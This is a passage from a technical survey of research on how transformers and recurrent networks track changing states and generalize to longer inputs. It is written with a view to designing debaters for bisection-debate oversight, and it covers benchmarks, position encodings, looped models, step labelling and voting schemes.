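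The results of both tests were consistent with the models merging neighbouring blocks. The share of positions whose state the classifier could read grew roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and deeper layers no longer used the values stored at the beginning of the sequence. Li and colleagues found no sign that the models went through the events one by one. They caution that a model using the merging method would show these patterns, but that the patterns do not prove a model uses exactly this method.

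Some models determined early on whether the final rearrangement was odd or even, then worked out the rest by merging. Every swap turns an even rearrangement into an odd one or the reverse, so after eight swaps only 60 of the 120 orders are possible. The order of the training data alone could determine which method a model learned.

All the models were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then deteriorated sharply, but those that used the odd-even count generally deteriorated sooner. Their answers could still have the correct parity (odd or even) after the state itself was wrong. A judge in a debate could check the parity of a claimed midpoint with little computation, but this check would miss many errors from a debater that worked this way.

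In theory, each extra layer doubles the number of events a network can merge, so going from four layers to eight should multiply that number by 16. In the small networks of He and colleagues, it rose by a factor of less than four.

### Four kinds of updates, tested up to 64,000 steps

Most states in real documents are easier to track than S₅. The November 2026 study *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* divides updates into four classes of increasing difficulty and tests them with a benchmark, StateBench. The benchmark's three easier versions are derived from a sequence that mixes exchanges with overwrites, so all four versions have the same number of variables and the same number of assignments in the same places.

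To compare architectures, the researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on up to 64,000. Besides transformers, they used Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that some recent language models combine with attention.

| Class | Example | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet (extended version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-trivial: a value never changes | let x = 4 | Learned, but accuracy fell on longer inputs | Correct up to 64,000 |
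| Aperiodic: a new value replaces the old one | x = 2 | Learned, but accuracy fell on longer inputs | Correct up to 64,000 |
| Soluble: the new value depends on the old one | x = x + 5 | Accuracy fell on longer inputs | Correct up to 64,000 |
| General finite: two variables exchange values | x, y = y, x | Not fully learned even at training lengths | Correct up to about 2,500 |

Transformers with rotary position encoding continued to perform well on the classes they had learned for inputs up to about ten times the training length. Those without position encoding began to fail as soon as inputs exceeded the training length. Models that combined attention with Gated DeltaNet performed much like Gated DeltaNet alone.

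The way Gated DeltaNet updates its memory explains why it can follow exchanges. Leaving aside its gate and any new information, an event changes the stored matrix S to

(I − β · k · kᵀ) · S

where I is the identity matrix, and the layer computes the vector k, which has length 1, and the number β from the event. Suppose that each row of S records who is in one room and that the event swaps rooms 1 and 2. The layer can set k to (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2. If β is 2, the update exchanges the first two rows exactly. If β is 1, it replaces both rows with their average, and the information about who was where is lost. The extended version allows β to go up to 2, while the restricted version stops at 1. The restricted version learned the exchanges at training lengths but failed as soon as the inputs got longer.

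The study's theoretical results depend on how precisely a network stores numbers. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, an idealized log-precision transformer, which attends equally to all the best-matching positions, can solve the r-trivial, aperiodic and soluble classes but no others. With a fixed number of bits and ordinary attention, the standard result covers only the r-trivial class. The trained transformers fell short of both results, since they failed on long inputs even when no value ever changed.

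The two harder classes are periodic, unlike the easier ones. Setting x to 2 repeatedly has the same effect as setting it once, but swapping two rooms repeatedly alternates between two orders. Repeated addition modulo some number also cycles, eventually returning to where it began.

Periodicity is closely linked to sensitivity, the share of steps at which changing a value could change the final answer. An overwrite erases the past, so most earlier changes no longer matter, while a series of swaps erases nothing. Median sensitivity in StateBench was 0.08 for the r-trivial and aperiodic classes, 0.76 for the soluble class and 0.75 for the general class. Among problems with swaps, the trained models did worse on those with higher sensitivity. Training on less sensitive examples first helped only the transformers with rotary encoding, and only slightly.

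Both kinds of problem occur in practice. In CruxEval, a collection of short Python functions for testing code understanding, sensitivity clustered near the two extremes. A designer can estimate sensitivity for a planned task by changing values at random steps and checking how often the result changes.

Language models without special training on these problems did worse. The researchers tested two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a transformer and a hybrid with the extended Gated DeltaNet, along with several smaller models. Each problem offered five possible final states, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter models did well on the r-trivial class and reached about 90% on the aperiodic class. On problems with exchanges, every model scored at chance at every length, even though the reported scores were the best of six text formats. Format made a large difference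 on r-trivial problems, where small models were almost perfect in one format and close to chance when the same problem described spreadsheet cells.

The commercial models in the study (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write the final state themselves. On the soluble and general classes, their accuracy fell to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens, or several hundred to a few thousand assignments at StateBench's typical 15 to 25 tokens each. The study does not report the reasoning settings, which may account for part of the failure, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved all five of Lee's 1,000-swap documents when it could reason first.

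### Learning from code that only sometimes shows the state

Many experiments on state tracking give the correct state after every event, which ordinary text rarely does. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) created a more realistic case from records of Python sessions. The commands rearranged five variables, and occasional print statements showed some of their values. The models learned by predicting the next token, as language models normally do.

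The researchers first trained Qwen3-0.6B, a transformer pretrained on ordinary text, on sessions of 64 commands. When each command swapped two variables and print statements were frequent, the model could learn to follow the state. Its accuracy fell quickly as print statements were reduced from one per command to one every four. When a command could rearrange all five variables at once, the model did not learn the task.

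They then trained a transformer and two versions of DeltaNet from scratch on the same data, each with about 280 million parameters. DeltaNet uses the update described above without the gate. Training had four stages of 15,000 sessions each. Sessions in the first stage had 8 commands with a print statement after each, and sessions in the last had 64 commands with one print statement for every eight. On sessions of 128 commands with a print statement every 16, only the extended DeltaNet reliably gave the right values, averaged over five training runs.

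In that model, a single head in layer 12 set β to 2 for most tokens. Scaling down β in this head sharply reduced the model's accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in that layer had no effect. The network had apparently learned to perform the exchanges one at a time, as the formula allows.

Real programs also contain events that the record does not fully show. For example, a program may swap two variables only if a random number is below 0.5, and the model must then keep probabilities for several possible states. Siems and colleagues argue that linear recurrent networks such as DeltaNet are poorly suited to this. If items 2 and 3 may have swapped places and a print statement then shows item 2 in position 2, item 3 must be in position 3, but its stored weight has fallen from 1 to 1/2. A linear update cannot scale the weight back up to 1, because the right factor depends on what is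 already stored. After 20 such rounds the weight is below one millionth, and rounding eventually erases it. The argument covers only the two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so others might still work.

### Architecture, training data or missing reasoning

Researchers disagree about why language models are bad at working out unrecorded states. One possible cause is the architecture. The code-trace study is the best evidence for this explanation, because the models were about the same size and had the same training data, but only one architecture learned the task. StateBench also supports it, as does the experiment on A₅, where a single recurrent layer was enough for a task that took a transformer more and more layers.

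But transformers can learn S₅ when the training data gives the state at every step. Transformers that Liu and colleagues trained this way followed 100 events with almost perfect accuracy. The architectures therefore seem to differ partly in how much help they need during training, at least for sequences of moderate length. For long sequences, a suitable architecture is not enough. The extended Gated DeltaNet can represent an exact solution for any number of exchanges, but in StateBench it stopped being reliable at about ten times its training length.

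The Olmo 3 hybrid is the main evidence for blaming the training data. It contains the extended Gated DeltaNet layers, and much smaller hybrids learned exchanges when trained on them directly. After pretraining on ordinary text and code, the Olmo 3 hybrid performed at chance even on the shortest sequences. The theoretical limit cannot explain this failure or the failure of Lee's models on two events. However, suitable data did not always help, which weakens the data explanation. Qwen3-0.6B failed to learn from code sessions when states appeared too rarely.

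Others think the main problem is demanding an answer without reasoning. Lee's two-event comparison supports this most directly, because the same model went from almost always wrong to almost always right once it wrote out intermediate steps. However, a gap in training could also explain this result, since the model had probably learned to carry out such steps in writing but not within a single pass. Even with reasoning, it gave the whole series of states correctly in only one of four attempts with 256 events.

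The theoretical limit is thus rarely why a debater fails on a query about a few events. The simplest change to try is letting it reason, and the next is training it on examples with the states written out. The architecture matters more when the debater must answer in one pass about hundreds of events, or when the training data seldom shows the state.

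## Transcripts longer than those seen in training

Designers train debaters and amplified models on work short enough for people to check, but they need these models for longer work. A debater trained on transcripts of 50 steps may later have to find or work out the state at step 400. This requires length generalization, the ability to solve problems longer than any seen in training. The need for it is easy to overlook in a bisection debate, because doubling the length of the transcript adds only one round, even though each debater has to search twice as many steps.

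### Parity and variable assignment

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared several ways of preparing a model for longer problems, using two tasks. In the first, parity, the model must say whether a row of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. In the second, it reads a short program that assigns true or false to variables and must give the last value. Both tasks have a state that a model could update one step at a time, so a method learned on short inputs could in principle work on long ones.

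The researchers fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on rows of 10 to 21 bits. Accuracy was almost perfect at those lengths but fell rapidly on longer rows, and a model with 64 billion parameters did no better than one with 244 million. The researchers then fixed the row at 30 bits and varied the number of ones. Models trained on rows with 10 to 20 ones were always right within that range and no better than chance outside it. Like Liu and colleagues' networks on the light-switch problem, these models had apparently learned which of the counts in their training data were odd, rather than a rule that works for any count.

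Anil and colleagues also tried putting solved examples in the input (prompting) and having the model write out its reasoning in a fixed format (a scratchpad).

| Method | Lengths seen in training or examples | Longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Almost perfect | Poor |
| Prompting | Poor | Poor |
| Fine-tuning and prompting | Almost perfect | Poor |
| Fine-tuning and scratchpad | Almost perfect | Poor |
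| Prompting and scratchpad | Fair | Fair |
| All three | Almost perfect | Almost perfect on some tasks |

Even when the fine-tuned models wrote out their steps in a scratchpad, they made mistakes on inputs longer than those in training. These mistakes appeared even in the first few steps, which the models had practiced many times. Anil and colleagues attributed them mainly to distractors, the parts of the input that do not matter for the current step.

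But later work has found that small transformers can do parity and addition on inputs longer than those seen in training if the text is suitably formatted. Large models that reason before answering can also now manage far longer computations, such as the 1,000 room swaps that Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed in Lee's tests.

### Failed lookup as the cause

*Your Context Is Not an Array* (Ebrahimi, Panchal and Memisevic, 2024) proposes that models fail on longer inputs because they cannot look up an item by its position. Its test case is running parity, in which the model writes the parity after each bit. At each step, the model must read the next bit, read the parity so far, and combine the two. The parity so far is the last token written, and combining two bits is easy to learn. That leaves reading the next bit as the likely source of failure, since the model must find, say, the 23rd bit of the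 input.

They fine-tuned three pretrained models of 350 to 560 million parameters, each with a different position encoding, on rows of 10 to 20 bits and tested them on rows of up to 60. The table shows the row 1, 0, 1, 1 in each format, with results for BLOOMZ-560M.

| Format | Text | Beyond 20 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scratchpad | 1 0 1 1 = 1 1 0 1 | Hardly better than no scratchpad |
| Interleaved scratchpad | 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 | Perfect |
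| Matching random words | cat 1 dog 0 sun 1 map 1 = cat 1 dog 1 sun 0 map 1 | Perfect |
| Random words that do not match | cat 1 dog 0 sun 1 map 1 = pen 1 box 1 tea 0 car 1 | Failed |
| The same symbol each time | # 1 # 0 # 1 # 1 = # 1 # 1 # 0 # 1 | Failed |
| A repeating cycle of ten colors | red 1 green 0 … = red 1 green 1 … | Failed |
| Consecutive numbers (b for 1, a for 0) | 1 b 2 a 3 b 4 b = 1 b 2 b 3 a 4 b | Failed |

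The interleaved scratchpad puts each parity directly after its bit, so the model never has to search for the bit. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the added words mnemonics, and these let the model search by content. It finds the earlier "sun" and reads the bit beside it. The model did almost as well when it wrote the words itself as when a program supplied them. Labeling only every second or third bit worked about as well as labeling all of them, but the benefit began to fade once the gap between labels exceeded five bits.

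The unsuccessful formats rule out some other explanations. If the extra tokens had helped by giving the model more room to compute, the repeated symbol would have worked too. If making each bit look different had been enough, the words would not have had to match.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also estimated how much each input token influenced each output on a row of 40 bits. A correct method would produce two diagonal lines, one for the current bit and one for the previous parity. Without labels, the line for the current bit broke up right after the 20th output, where the training lengths ended. With matching words, it continued almost perfectly.

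For running parity, this is good evidence that lookup causes the failure. The maps alone would show only that bad lookups and wrong answers occur together, but changing the format to remove the lookup also removed the failure. The lookup explanation also fits Anil and colleagues' finding about distractors, since a model that cannot find the right bit will be misled by the others.

The evidence is weaker for transcripts in general. Parity has a one-bit state and a trivial update, so once a model finds each bit, little else can go wrong. With a series of room swaps, a model could find every swap and still apply one incorrectly. The study's only other task was addition, where matching labels helped models trained on 5 to 10 digits with sums of up to 14 digits.

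Labels had no effect on models trained from random starting weights, possibly because models learn to read the token next to a label during pretraining on ordinary text. A model trained with words as labels became less accurate when the labels were numbers instead. Unfamiliarity may also explain why consecutive numbers, the obvious labels for a transcript, failed. The model had seen only 1 to 20 in training, always in the same places, and then had to use 21 and above. The experiment therefore does not show that step numbers are bad labels for a model trained on the whole range.

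### Which tasks should extend

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, offered a general rule based on RASP, a programming language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer layer can do. Their version, RASP-L, leaves out operations that are hard to learn. They conjectured that a transformer will probably extend a task to greater lengths under three conditions:

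- a single transformer can solve the task at every length;
- the solution is a short RASP-L program;
- the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on longer inputs.

RASP-L can compare two positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do arithmetic on them. It excludes halving, for example, because learned position encodings that support halving on 20 items may not support it on 50. Bisection debate relies on halving, which is another reason to have a program calculate the midpoints.

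In experiments, models trained to copy lists of up to 40 different items copied lists of 50 perfectly. When the lists contained only two symbols, so that items repeated, copying failed beyond the training length. A model can copy a list of distinct items by finding the last item it wrote in the original list and taking the one that follows. When items repeat, the last item written matches several places in the list. A transcript in which the same state recurs causes the same difficulty.

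In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture using C-RASP, a related language built on counting. A C-RASP program can count the earlier tokens that meet a condition, then add, subtract and compare such counts. Programs in their extended version can also refer to tokens at a fixed distance and to positions that repeat with a fixed period.

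Two questions about the eight room swaps show the difference. The ability to answer "Have more swaps involved room 1 than room 2?" should extend to transcripts of any length. The program counts both kinds of event, finds 3 and 4, and compares them. Attention is good at this because comparing shares of the input gives the same result as comparing totals. The ability to answer "Has an odd number of swaps involved room 1?" should not extend, because this is the parity task, which Huang and colleagues prove no C-RASP program can solve. Knowing which count is larger does not help, since one more swap involving room 1 always reverses the answer.

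Some tasks that look easier are also impossible in C-RASP, such as reporting the most recent symbol that was not filler. A model must do this to find the latest value of an overwritten variable. This may be why transformers in the November 2026 state-tracking benchmark lost accuracy on long inputs even when new values simply replaced old ones.

The theorem describes an idealized form of training. For each length n, a learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and is close to the simplest such transformer by a particular measure. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n, from some n onward. Real training sees only a sample of inputs and does not search for the simplest solution. Even so, the theory predicted the outcome of experiments that trained models on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up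 to 150. The models generalized to the longer inputs on the 13 of 17 pattern-recognition tasks for which the researchers had found a program, and failed on the other four.

In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that designers can use to decide whether a process with finitely many states has a C-RASP program. They trained small transformers to track the state in 125 such processes on inputs of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on inputs of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect on processes with a program and collapsed on the others.

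Intuition would not be a reliable substitute for the algorithm. Models generalized to longer strings made of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", but not to longer strings made of "ab" and "aabb". If a counts as a step up and b as a step down, every trip below zero in the first language must reach −2 exactly once. The number of trips below zero must therefore equal the number of visits to −2 at every return to zero, and C-RASP can check this. In the second language, a trip above zero may reach 2 once or not at all, so the number of trips need not match the number of visits to 2, and comparing them cannot reveal a trip that reaches 2 twice.

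The room swaps fail the test too, because C-RASP cannot track any process whose events form a group, meaning that every event can be undone, unless the events change nothing. A model that answers in one pass therefore cannot track swaps between even two rooms.

### What written reasoning adds

Zhou and colleagues explain the benefit of written reasoning in the same terms. It turns a task of n steps into n tasks of one step, each of which may have a short program. With labels on the bits and a suitable scratchpad, most of their models generalized to parity on 50 bits once training included inputs of more than 35 bits. Without a scratchpad, performance was at chance on inputs only five tokens longer than those in training.

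*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that reasoning written in a fixed vocabulary can solve only problems in TC⁰ if each step has a C-RASP program. Under the usual conjecture, that excludes tracking five rooms. A transformer can carry out such computations by writing out its reasoning, but then there is no guarantee that it can learn to continue them past its training length.

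The limit disappears if the vocabulary grows with the problem, so that every location has its own label, and if the reasoning records each change of value. A transformer can then in theory learn to simulate any computer program at any length. This result agrees with the experiments on matching words and gives a theoretical reason to use labels in long transcripts. Claude Sonnet 5.5's success on 1,000 swaps is consistent with the theorem, which rules out a guarantee of success at unlimited lengths but allows success at a particular length.

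### Separate solutions for separate lengths

A model could still have learned one method and applied it badly to long inputs. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, found evidence of a deeper problem, which is that transformers learn each length largely on its own. They measured how many training examples a model needed for one length at a time and for all lengths together, and defined a sharing factor:

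κ = (total examples for separate models, one per length) / (examples for one model covering all lengths)

κ is above 1 if practice at one length helps at others. A value near 1 suggests separate solutions for different lengths, and a value below 1 means the lengths interfere with each other.

The main task was to add 2 to 10 numbers modulo 5, which amounts to tracking a state with five possible values. For a six-layer transformer, κ was near or below 1 in every format. It was lowest, at 0.28, when the model wrote out the running totals after reading the whole input, meaning that nine separate models, one for each length, together needed only 28% as many examples as one model for all nine lengths. Transformers still learned most efficiently in this format. For up to 20 numbers, they needed about 1,700 examples, compared with 2 million when they had to give each running total in a single pass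 as the number arrived.

Recurrent networks had values of κ far above 1 when they gave each total as they read the number or gave only the final answer. When they had to read the whole input before writing the totals, κ fell to about 1, probably because they could not hold it all in memory. The networks succeeded on longer inputs when sharing was high and failed when it was low.

Adding thousands of short transcripts may therefore do little for a transformer's accuracy on long ones. But training on a single length may be no better, since Zhou and colleagues saw no generalization at all on a counting task when every example had the same length. The sharing results come from small models trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and a pretrained model may share more.

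### Running the same layers repeatedly

One way to encourage a reusable method is to apply the same layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reported that models built this way handled longer copying, parity and addition problems than the comparison methods did.

*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (Jung, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on a close equivalent of the room swaps, in which five people exchange colored balls. The models trained on sequences of 2 to 10 swaps and learned only from the correct final state. The looped models ran their layers once per swap. The table gives the percentage of final states that were completely correct, averaged over three training runs, for models without position encoding.

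| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps | 40–80 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 7 layers | 28.1 | 0.0 | About 0 |
| Ordinary, 12 wider layers | 38.1 | 0.0 | About 0 |
| Looped, 1 layer | 90.6 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Looped, 4 wider layers | 99.4 | 35.1 | 0.2 |

The seven-layer model used about as much computation in training as the single looped layer, so the advantage comes from reusing the layer. But the advantage soon disappears as the number of swaps grows. At 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models placed each ball correctly only about 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

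Running more loops than in training helped slightly but did not restore accuracy on the longest inputs. In one model, 25% more loops raised accuracy on 20 to 40 swaps from 20.0% to 29.4%, but tripling the loops raised it only to 24.4%.

These results also depend on writing each swap as a single token. When the swaps were short sentences, as they would be in most real transcripts, the single looped layer did not learn the task without a position encoding. With a position encoding, it was perfect on 2 to 10 swaps but right only 0.3% of the time on 11 to 19.

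### How position encodings compare

If a model gives every position its own code, an input longer than any in training contains codes the model was never trained on. Zhou et al. and Huang et al. avoided this by shifting training examples to different places in a longer window, so that their models trained on every code. But the models still failed to compute parity on inputs longer than the training examples.

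Other encodings have different weaknesses. Jung and colleagues compared three options for looped models that read each swap as one token.

| Looped layers | Position encoding | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 90.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | A different code for each position | 18.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | Codes that repeat every 2 swaps | 87.1 | 3.9 |
| 6 | None | 97.5 | 19.3 |
| 6 | Codes that repeat every 2 swaps | 99.0 | 27.3 |
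| 6 | Codes that repeat every 5 swaps | 49.5 | 2.9 |

A transformer without a position encoding still gets some information about order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. The gain from codes that repeat every two swaps is uncertain. In the six-layer models, individual runs on 20 to 40 swaps ranged from 10.8% to 29.4% without an encoding and from 23.0% to 35.2% with the repeating codes.

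No single positional encoding is best for every task. Huang and colleagues show that a model needs position information to decide whether a row of identical symbols has even length, since nothing else distinguishes the symbols. Rotary encoding also did better than no encoding in the November 2026 benchmark. But in the 2024 parity experiments, the standard scratchpad failed with learned encodings, rotary encodings and ALiBi, which weakens attention as distance grows.

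Rotary encoding matters most in practice because so many language models use it. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, published in September, analyze why it becomes unreliable in long inputs. The encoding rotates numbers in pairs, and each pair has its own speed. At a distance of m tokens, the score for a match is

score(m) = sum over all pairs n of |z(n)| · cos(m · ω(n) + φ(n))

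where ω(n) is the speed of pair n, and the content of the two tokens determines its strength |z(n)| and starting angle φ(n). With typical settings, the fastest pair turns more than 5,000 times over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn.

Fast pairs can separate neighboring tokens, but over long distances their contribution resembles random noise and can make a wrong item score higher than the right one merely because of their positions. Wu and colleagues call this semantic reversal. Slow pairs keep the ranking stable but hardly change from one token to the next, so a model that relies on them cannot tell adjacent positions apart, a failure called positional insensitivity. Under certain conditions, a given comparison has a context length beyond which at least one of these failures must occur. The result covers a single attention head, so a model whose heads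 specialize could do better than the bound suggests.

Wu and colleagues measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 task settings. Reasoning tasks suffered mainly from semantic reversal, and tasks that required retrieving one of several items suffered mainly from positional insensitivity. The models differed on tasks that ask for the item next to a given one, which ranked among the three most prone to semantic reversal in Qwen but only between 34th and 38th in Llama. A debater does this kind of lookup whenever it compares an entry with the previous one, so the designer would have to test which weakness mainly affects the particular model.

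Strengthening or weakening the fast pairs, without further training, improved accuracy in just under two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. These are the best results from several adjustments tried on the same examples, so the gains on new examples would probably be smaller.

### What a training length tells a designer

Token count alone can be a poor measure of how far a transcript exceeds those seen in training. In Anil and colleagues' parity experiment, every row had 30 bits, but the failures depended on the number of 1s. In their experiment with programs, the length of the longest chain of dependent variables mattered more than the number of lines, and models handled longer programs if the chains were no longer than in training. A designer should therefore compare new transcripts with the training transcripts by number of state changes and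 length of dependency chains, as well as by number of tokens. A 200-line transcript in which each result depends on the last may be harder than a 1,000-line transcript of mostly independent checks.

Performance on longer transcripts should also depend on the type of query. If training covered a good mix of lengths, a model should still be able to compare counts or find an entry by a unique label. It should eventually fail to find the latest of several entries for the same variable, or to track exchanges in a single pass. The direction of the search should matter less. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that C-RASP treats the item to the left of a match the same as the item to the right, and copying backward the same as copying forward. If a model is much better in one direction, its training is the more likely cause.

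A designer cannot infer how far a model will work beyond the lengths seen in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate, from the size of the solution, how long the training examples must be before a perfect learner can be sure of the right one. This holds even for transformers with two layers, because two C-RASP programs may agree on every short input and first differ on a very long one, and no general method can decide whether they ever differ. For transformers that use a fixed number of bits throughout, a bound exists, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

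These bounds cover the worst case, but the problem also appears to occur in practice. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) discusses a family of parity variants that all have C-RASP programs, so transformers should generalize to longer inputs, although a model might first need an astronomically large number of examples. The ratio between training length and usable length also varies. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, while training on 30 digits was enough for 60.

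Good results slightly beyond the training range are also weak evidence of accuracy on much longer transcripts. The best looped model in Jung and colleagues' study was right 99.4% of the time at up to about twice its training length, but almost never at four to eight times. Accuracy within the training range is even weaker evidence. Anil and colleagues found that models differing only in settings such as the learning rate could fit the training lengths equally well and still get very different results on longer inputs.

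The safest course is to train on transcripts as long as those the debater will face. This is possible even if people can judge only much shorter examples of the real work. A program can generate a transcript of 10,000 room swaps along with every correct state, so a model can practice lookup and error location at full length.

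## Ways to make the state at a step available

Training on long transcripts can make a model better at answering step queries. A designer can also change the scheme to make the queries easier. The model can write down every state as it works. A program can label the steps, and it can also keep the state itself. Each model call can be given only the part of the record it needs. Many schemes will need a combination of these.

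### Writing every state down

A model that writes down the state after each event only has to work out one event at a time. To answer a later question about the state at step i, it can look up the recorded state instead of computing it.

Lee cites a 2024 theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal that, under standard conjectures, a transformer can recognize every regular language if the number of reasoning steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. A regular language is a set of sequences that a machine with finitely many states can recognize by reading each sequence once, in order. Room swaps fit this description because five people in five rooms have only 120 possible arrangements.

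The theorem guarantees that a suitable transformer exists, but a trained model may still get an update wrong. In November 2026, Lee measured how often this happens. Each test document gave five people's starting rooms and listed 100, 300 or 1,000 swaps in numbered lines. The task was to work out where everyone ended up. Ten models each attempted five documents with 1,000 swaps, using reasoning but no code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 each solved four, Grok 4.7 solved one, and the other four models solved none.

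One of the five documents ended with everyone back in their starting rooms, so a model that ignored the swaps would also have scored one out of five. Of the four models that solved none, three placed fewer people correctly, on average, than they would have by ignoring the swaps. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every document without answering.

Opus succeeded, but it took nearly three minutes and cost 58 cents per document. A debater should therefore write the states once and save them, instead of starting again for each midpoint state in a bisection debate.

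Lee's results also help explain why leading models did badly on long inputs in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*. Lee retested some of them with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. On 30 problems in which new values depended on old ones, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 17 and got them all right, so its failures came from the limit. GPT-6 Sol reached the limit only twice but solved just one problem. With four times as many tokens and a high reasoning setting, it solved four. Raising the token limit would therefore fix the failures of some debaters but hardly help others.

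*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that received feedback only on their final answers. Allowing longer reasoning during training kept improving accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problems after accuracy on familiar ones had leveled off. A designer who sets the reasoning budget for training by looking only at familiar problems may set it too low.

The amount of text needed to record complete states grows with the number of steps and the size of the state. Recording 1,000 states takes 5,000 letters for five rooms, but would take a billion values for a program with a million variables. Recording only what each step changed, as in full-transcript debate, keeps the record short, but anyone who needs the complete state has to assemble it from earlier entries.

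### Staying accurate over many steps

Small differences in accuracy per step have a large effect over a long run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model in which each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, and nothing corrects a mistake. The number of steps that the system completes without error half the time is then

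H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This is 69 steps if p is 99% and 693 steps if p is 99.9%.

Their experiments showed that real models can do worse than this because p falls as the work goes on. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half the runs.

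To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models handled long histories better, but their accuracy still fell when the histories contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. For models that did not reason, removing the earlier turns also reduced the loss of accuracy.

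A debater in a bisection debate sees its own earlier midpoint states, so one wrong state could make the next more likely to be wrong. To reduce this risk, the designer can let the debater reason before each answer or start each round in a new context. Either way, the states should be saved outside the model's private reasoning, because the model may not see that reasoning in later turns. The Qwen3 models, for example, saw only their answers from earlier turns.

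Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. These models date from 2025, and numbers can be added in any order, so the figures are a poor guide to how many swaps a current model can follow.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went further by starting a new call for every step. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Each call received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position, and the system passed both to the next call.

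At every step, the system drew answers from the model until one answer was ahead of all others by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of completing the task without error is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. For a model that is wrong once in 1,000 steps, this chance is practically zero with k = 1, about 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. The number of votes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

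With k = 3, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without built-in reasoning, made every move correctly. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some steps were unusually difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. This helped mainly by reducing the number of steps at which several answers were wrong together.

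The result depends on conditions that many oversight tasks do not meet. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. The positions of the disks and the previous move fully described the state in a compact form. Votes counted as the same only if they matched exactly, which free-text answers rarely would. If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting makes the error more likely. Voting among copies of one model also does not protect against a false statement that all the copies tend to make.

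### Labeling the steps

A written state is useful only if the model can find it. The table shows the transcript of the eight room swaps with and without labels.

| Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|
| Rooms 1 and 2 swap. BACDE | Event 1: rooms 1 and 2 swap. State 1: BACDE |
| Rooms 2 and 3 swap. BCADE | Event 2: rooms 2 and 3 swap. State 2: BCADE |
| Rooms 1 and 4 swap. DCABE | Event 3: rooms 1 and 4 swap. State 3: DCABE |
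| Rooms 3 and 5 swap. DCEBA | Event 4: rooms 3 and 5 swap. State 4: DCEBA |
| Rooms 2 and 4 swap. DBECA | Event 5: rooms 2 and 4 swap. State 5: DBECA |
| Rooms 1 and 3 swap. EBDCA | Event 6: rooms 1 and 3 swap. State 6: EBDCA |
| Rooms 4 and 5 swap. EBDAC | Event 7: rooms 4 and 5 swap. State 7: EBDAC |
| Rooms 2 and 5 swap. ECDAB | Event 8: rooms 2 and 5 swap. State 8: ECDAB |

To give the state after event 6, a model has to count lines in the left-hand version but can search for "State 6" in the right-hand one. The labels also make errors easier to locate, because a model that notices a wrong state can copy the number beside it, which identifies the entry even if another entry contains the same state.

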